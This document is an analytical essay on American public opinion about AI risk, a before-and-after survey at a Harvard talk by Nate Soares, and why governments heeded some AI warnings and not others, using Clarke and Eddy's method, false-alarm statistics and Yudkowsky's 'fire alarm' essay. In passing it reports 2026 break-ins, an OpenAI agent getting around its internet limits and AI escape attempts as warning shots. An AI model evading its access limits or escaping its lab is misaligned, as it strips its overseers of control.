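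In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, only 51 per cent chose coordination. Six in ten Democrats supported it, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. Many people seem to want a global response without their own government being bound by other countries' decisions.

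### Priorities, votes and data centres

AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could have rated every goal that highly, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China, the administration's main argument against slowing down. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control.

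People are much less likely to raise the subject themselves. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 rarely more than about 1 per cent named advancing technology of any kind. That is far below the 75 per cent who thought AI could threaten humanity and the 80 per cent who wanted the government to prioritise human control. Politicians have little reason to spend time on a danger that people acknowledge only when asked.

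The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026, at least for AI as a whole. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said the issue was crucial or a major factor in their choice for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* says it covered "AI and data centers". Under either wording, a voter angry about electricity bills and a voter afraid of runaway AI would have given the same answer, so Lau and colleagues are generous in reading the result as a mandate to address AI policy. The result also cannot be compared directly with Gallup's 1 per cent, because the pollster raised the topic. In Wisconsin, voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

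Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed building data centres in their communities. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, including one who wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. Some opponents therefore worried about safety, but most talked about other things, and a town can vote on a data centre but not on a model's hidden goals.

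Jobs were another large worry. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News (2026) also found that most people expected losses, but younger people were somewhat less likely to. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* includes a response from a father who believed ChatGPT had turned his teenage daughter against her family. The institute did not formally code its open-ended answers, so they show how angry some parents are but not how many share the fear. On this evidence, data centres and jobs did more than loss of control to make AI a voting issue in 2026.

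The issue may last until the next presidential election. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection, though someone who cared only about jobs could also say yes. In a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states, taken around election day, about 88 per cent wanted their candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year, according to Segye Ilbo's *미 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. The publication *Transformer* headlined its own 2028 poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". In the same series, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*, finds that the front-runners already differ clearly on the issue.

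### What happened when an audience heard the argument

Polls show what people think before anyone has challenged their views. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarised his case for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard University. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand, including that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier systems. The audience then had about 13 minutes for questions.

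Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Respondents chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. They also rated their confidence and said whether they agreed with the one-sentence statement of 2023.

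The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, so the change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

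| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All the groups had started with similar estimates, so the event seems to have caused the later differences. Newcomers may have been hearing good arguments for the first time, while the better informed had already taken them into account. Or newcomers may have been less able to see flaws in the arguments. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and the fall among experts amounts to two people. Confidence also rose, again most among those who had heard only a little. The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimates went from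 17 per cent before the event to 28 per cent afterwards.

The audience was not typical of the public or of Harvard. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of voters in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. After the event, 96 per cent agreed. People who attend an event about a book with that title are probably more open to its argument than people who don't. Half the audience did not complete both surveys, and some who did may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

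The study had other weaknesses. Its two authors were the speaker and his questioner. They had no comparison group that heard a sceptic or a talk on another subject, and they did not survey the audience again weeks later, when the effect might have faded. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but it does not show that it would change the views of people who never think about AI.

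### Science fiction and distrust of the companies

There is little direct evidence for the common explanation that the public disbelieves warnings of runaway AI because they sound like a film. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about the AP-NORC poll, and said that people relate to it. He did not use the film to dismiss the danger, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Films may make the danger easier to imagine as well as easier to laugh at. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by showing randomly chosen people the same warning, just after reminding some of them of a film.

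There is much more evidence that the public distrusts the companies giving the warning. In the July 2023 poll, 82 per cent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox in *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* that people had learned from a decade of crises caused by technology. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies came fourth among the bodies Americans wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists.

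People can distrust a company and still believe its warning. About three-quarters of Democrats and Republicans in the July 2023 poll thought AI could threaten humanity's existence. If independents answered similarly, more than half of all voters must have both believed in the danger and distrusted the executives. Distrust seems to make people want outside regulation. It may also make them doubt specific warnings from specific companies, but these polls did not test that. Voters also have no obvious alternative to turn to. Labow reports that in September 2026, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

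Both explanations also require more disbelief than the polls found. Most Americans accept that the danger is possible, and resignation may partly explain why they so rarely act on it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe, but a majority expected companies to develop superhuman AI. Theusch said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

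## Why some warnings moved governments and others did not

Governments acted within months on the warnings of 2023, but not on the sharper ones of 2025. Americans were worried in both years, so public opinion alone cannot explain the difference. The table compares the seven warnings on the four tests of whether a warning was heeded. "Not shown" means there is no good evidence that the measures reduced the danger.

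| Who warned | What they asked for | Main reply | Noticed | Accepted | Acted on | Acted on enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norbert Wiener, 1959 | That scientists think harder about where their work leads | Machines have no will of their own | Partly | Little sign of it | No; officials studied jobs | No |
| I. J. Good, 1965 and 1998 | In 1965, to build the machine early; in 1998, nothing | Later critics said research gets harder, so progress would slow | No | No | No | No |
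| Nick Bostrom, 2014 | Research on control before superintelligence arrives | General AI is decades away | Yes | As possible, not as urgent | A research plan | Not shown |
| Signatories of the 2023 letters | A six-month pause; priority for extinction risk | It is too early for laws, and present harms matter more | Yes | Yes | Reporting rules, voluntary tests, a summit | Not shown |
| Supporters of California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties, audits and liability | The bill covers the wrong models and lacks evidence | Yes | Yes | A veto, then a weaker law | Not shown |
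| Yudkowsky, Soares and the signatories of the 2025 statement | A ban on superintelligence | Rivals would build it anyway | Probably | By few in power | No | No |
| Heads and staff of AI companies, 2026 | A slower pace, outside evaluators, binding rules | The danger is a "hoax" | Yes | By many in Congress, not by the president | A voluntary accord and a channel to China | Too early to tell |

Officials have noticed nearly every warning since Bostrom's book, and most of the failures have come at the later tests.

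### Clarke and Eddy's method

Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism chief before the attacks of September 2001, had warned about al-Qaeda. In 2017 he and R. P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence company, published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*. Cassandra is the princess in Greek myth who foresees disaster but is never believed. Clarke and Eddy studied experts who had predicted disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and looked for what the cases had in common.

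Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy's book *Warnings* lists 24 factors for judging a warning, according to a review in The Washington Times (2017). The factors fall into four groups: the threat, the decision makers, the warner and the critics. The user scores each group as high, medium, low or absent. A warning may be ignored because the threat seems outlandish or has no precedent. Decision makers may each leave the problem to someone else, or dislike the remedy for ideological reasons, and critics may have money or a reputation at stake. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke said that a good warner is a recognised expert who works from data and challenges other experts to "prove me wrong".

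The meaning of a high score is not entirely clear. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says the common attributes should help to separate people who are likely to be right from baseless scaremongers. The Washington Times describes the score as a guide to whether a warning will be accepted. Many of the factors relate only to acceptance. For example, an official who avoids responsibility will do so whether the warning is true or false, so his avoidance is not evidence that the warner is right.

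Machine superintelligence was one of the unresolved warnings in Clarke and Eddy's book. In an article for the technology site GeekWire, they asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra and left the question open. He had told them that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew which, it would be too late to act. Clarke and Eddy were less careful about expert opinion. In *Book review*, Bayesian Investor, a professional investor, quotes the book's claim that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, and replies that fewer than half did.

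### Wiener, Bostrom and the laboratory staff of 2026

Wiener does well as a warner because he had founded a field and his evidence was a working program. But Clarke's Cassandras say that no other expert could prove them wrong, and Arthur Samuel claimed to have proved Wiener wrong. Samuel could count as the best-informed judge of the warning, because he had written the program, or as a critic with an interest in rejecting it, because he worked for IBM. Clarke's method has no rule for choosing between these views, so the only way to settle the question is to examine the arguments.

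It is unclear whether Bostrom counted as an "expert", because he was a philosopher and in 2014 there was no superintelligence for anyone to study. He also had an argument but no data. He would score poorly on Clarke's description, yet Clarke and Eddy took Yudkowsky seriously for much the same argument. Most AI researchers were sceptical. One of the 24 factors is "erroneous consensus", meaning that the experts agree and are mistaken, so the user can't score it without already knowing whether Bostrom was right.

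The laboratory staff of 2026 score better than either man. They build the systems they are worried about, and real companies have suffered break-ins. But few outsiders can try to prove them wrong, because the companies hold the records. The 24 factors include a critic's personal or professional investment, but none covers a warner who may profit. The higher score is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the larger forecast is correct.

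### Choosing the prophets afterwards

The main objection to the method is that Clarke and Eddy chose most of their prophets after the disasters had happened. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette pointed out that he could write a blog for every major city predicting an economic crash, be right about a few of them, and still deserve no attention. Bayesian Investor makes the same point about the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. Thousands of similarly competent people warn about companies, and their correct warnings look much like their mistaken ones. When the reviewer applied the 24 factors to the book's own cases, the warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud rated as a fairly low priority, and several other warnings rated only a "maybe".

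A better study would compare warnings that officials believed with similar ones they did not. The book contains a partial example. Several people warned that Japan was underestimating tsunamis, and at least one was believed, so his nuclear site had adequate protection. Bayesian Investor could find no difference between him and the others except that he may have been more confident or louder.

Even a good test can leave officials with mostly false alarms. Suppose they receive 100 warnings of catastrophe, of which 5 are true, and their test passes 80 per cent of true warnings and 20 per cent of false ones. The test would then pass 4 true warnings and 19 false ones.

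- Of the 5 true warnings, 4 pass and 1 fails.
- Of the 95 false warnings, 19 pass and 76 fail.
- So 23 warnings pass, and 4 of them are true: 4 ÷ 23 is about 17 per cent.

The test has raised the chance that a warning is true from 5 to 17 per cent, but officials who act on every warning that passes will still be wrong about five times in six. The chance that a passing warning is true depends on how many warnings were true to begin with. If 1 in 100 is true, a warning that passes has a 4 per cent chance of being true, and if 20 in 100 are true, it has a 50 per cent chance. Nobody knows the real proportion for warnings of catastrophe, let alone for warnings about AI.

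### When 17 per cent is enough

A warning that is probably false may still justify action. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and completely prevents the disaster. Taking it for all 23 warnings costs £23 billion and prevents four disasters, so it is worthwhile if each disaster would cost more than £5.75 billion. If the precaution only halves the damage, the threshold doubles to £11.5 billion.

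The economist Talbot Page set out the general rule in 1978. As the National Academies summarise it, officials need to know how bad a missed danger would be, how bad a false alarm would be, and how likely each is. When the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, Page thought that "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety might be enough to act on, without proof that harm was more likely than not.

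The rule has limits. The National Academies point out that caution protects people only if it does not use up resources they need elsewhere and if removing one hazard does not create another. Sunstein (2003) goes further, arguing that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation and inaction each carry risks and the principle forbids both. Halting AI carries larger risks than auditing it, so a halt needs a stronger case.

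If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, any chance of it justifies any precaution. One of the 77 warnings that failed the test was true, a chance of 1.3 per cent, so officials would have to act on those warnings as well. That would make the test useless, so the size of a disaster cannot justify a costly measure by itself.

When a warning has a 17 per cent chance of being true, the sensible response is often to investigate further. If officials put the 23 warnings through a second test, as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 3 true and 4 false ones would pass, and each warning that passed would have a 46 per cent chance of being true. An independent test is hard to arrange for AI because the same small group of researchers writes the warnings, runs the tests and advises governments.

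### How often alarms are false

Hansen and Tickner made the fullest count of false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as unnecessary regulation or needless scares about health and the environment. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists could later say with high confidence that the suspected danger did not exist.

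Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did not return in force. Of the others, 28 were listed as real risks, including acid rain, and 32 as still undecided. Regulators had never acted in 11 cases. The remaining 13 involved other risks that the critics had left out, or a choice between one risk and another.

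Four is surprisingly few, given that many of the cases came from writers trying to prove that governments overreact. But *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) objected to an earlier version of the study because it labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating a disputed statistical link as a proven cause. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 36, or 41 per cent.

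The count also covers only what regulators did. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer, for instance, was discussed mostly in journals and newspapers, and no regulator acted on it. Officials may rarely act on false alarms because they reject most of them, so the study is compatible with 95 warnings in 100 being false.

The swine flu case shows how respected scientists can be wrong for good reasons. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu strain, and one soldier died. The strain was related to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without a major epidemic. The experts who met President Gerald Ford voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of a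 rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

Even so, the decision was defensible. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million, while the flu pandemic of 1957 had killed 70,000 people and cost the country $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented losses on that scale, a 3 per cent chance of an epidemic was enough to justify the money. But the officials were wrong to pass over a cheaper option. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee hardly discussed this, partly because distribution might have taken too long. Governments that fear runaway AI have a similar choice between stopping development now and making sure they could stop it quickly later.

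Other predictions failed more badly. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but on a far smaller scale, and farmers greatly increased their harvests. Ehrlich was a respected scientist with real data on population growth, so he would have scored well as a warner. The warning of computer failures on 1 January 2000 is harder to classify. Few failures happened, but programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the warning may have looked false because people heeded it.

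### Four explanations tested

Clarke blames many failures on "first occurrence syndrome", the habit of discounting whatever has never happened before. This fits the AI warnings in general, since nobody has ever permanently lost control of a machine, but it doesn't explain why governments acted in 2023 after mostly not acting in 2016. There was no precedent in either year. By 2023, however, ministers could use ChatGPT themselves, and seeing the advance in ability seems to have made the warning believable. The break-ins of 2026 then provided a small precedent, but by early December Congress had still passed no law.

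The distance of the predicted danger explains the early cases better. Obama's officials thought general AI was decades away and gave that as a reason for doing little, and the first governments to act did so after Geoffrey Hinton and others had shortened their forecasts. Ethics Unwrapped, a project at the University of Texas, explains that AI developers can easily picture losing money to a competitor but can hardly imagine being overpowered by a machine nobody has built. A near date may be necessary for governments to act, but it has not been enough. Yudkowsky and Soares considered the danger urgent in 2025 but did not persuade governments to act, and Dario Amodei's fear of a swarm within six to twelve months led only to voluntary measures.

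Governments' responses depended largely on what they were asked to do. Wiener and Good gave them nothing to enact. Bostrom's supporters asked for research and got some. In 2023 governments refused the pause but took up testing and reporting, which were far less burdensome. No part of the ban proposed in 2025 was as easy to adopt. SB 1047 is the main exception. It was specific enough for a legislature to pass, but the governor vetoed it, so even a workable request needs an official willing to accept its drawbacks.

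Suspicion of warners who profit from AI is the weakest of the four explanations. Wiener, a university professor with no AI company to promote, had almost no influence on policy. The heads of AI companies, who have a great deal to gain, have briefed the UN Security Council and signed an agreement with the president. Owning the technology gives a warner access to officials. It may also make him less convincing to them, but officials who wanted to act could always cite Hinton or Yoshua Bengio instead.

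None of the four explains why the US government reversed its position between 2023 and 2025, even though AI was becoming more capable and forecast timelines were getting shorter. By 2025 Trump had taken office, and his officials objected to regulation itself and feared losing a race with China. Clarke mentions remedies that are "ideologically abhorrent" to the person who must adopt them, and regulation was such a remedy for these officials. Seven cases are too few to separate these causes with confidence, and they are not a random sample, since people remember them partly because AI later became important.

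Most of the qualities that persuade a government to act on a warning are not what makes it true. The swine flu warning had almost all the persuasive qualities that the AI warnings lacked. Earlier epidemics gave it a precedent, the danger was expected the next winter, the request was for a $135 million vaccine program, and an agency already existed to handle it. Congress approved the money with little debate, but the epidemic never came.

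### Whether 2026 was a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) offered a more pessimistic explanation. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but one with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent.

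Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so leaving the building is no longer embarrassing. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm. There would be signs, but people could always dispute what they meant, and none short of AGI itself would bring general agreement that it was close.

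Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong about when it will arrive, others are unlikely to agree on a sign that it is coming.

The break-ins of 2026 do not refute this. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory page that discusses the essay, distinguishes a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, from an agreed sign that AGI is near. Its example of an agreed sign is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people had accepted beforehand what the medal would mean. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, but people still did not agree that AGI was near. After the break-ins a year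 later, the president and the head of Anthropic disagreed about whether the danger was real.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about how people would act without an alarm. He expected most people who were waiting for certainty to act too late or never. But governments held the Bletchley summit without an agreed alarm, and in 2026 two leading companies paused training and members of both parties wrote bills. Grace (2021), who runs the surveys of AI researchers, had argued that the alarm was the wrong comparison. According to *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her essay, she thought opinion usually shifts through accumulating evidence and "brave people calling the problem early", so no single alarm matters much. Events since 2023 fit her account better than his.

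Two of his other predictions were fairly accurate. He wrote that an institution that has failed badly will not suddenly become competent at the next shock, and in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got around its internet limits. He also thought that any public panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers. The closest thing to a revolt in 2026 was over data centres, though their noise and electricity bills are not trivial to the people who live beside them.

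His essay also describes a practical test. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. Governments could ask experts the same question and say in advance what they would do if the experts turned out to be wrong. The White House listed milestones in 2016 but attached no action to them. Anthropic did attach an action, a pledge to pause, but later dropped it.
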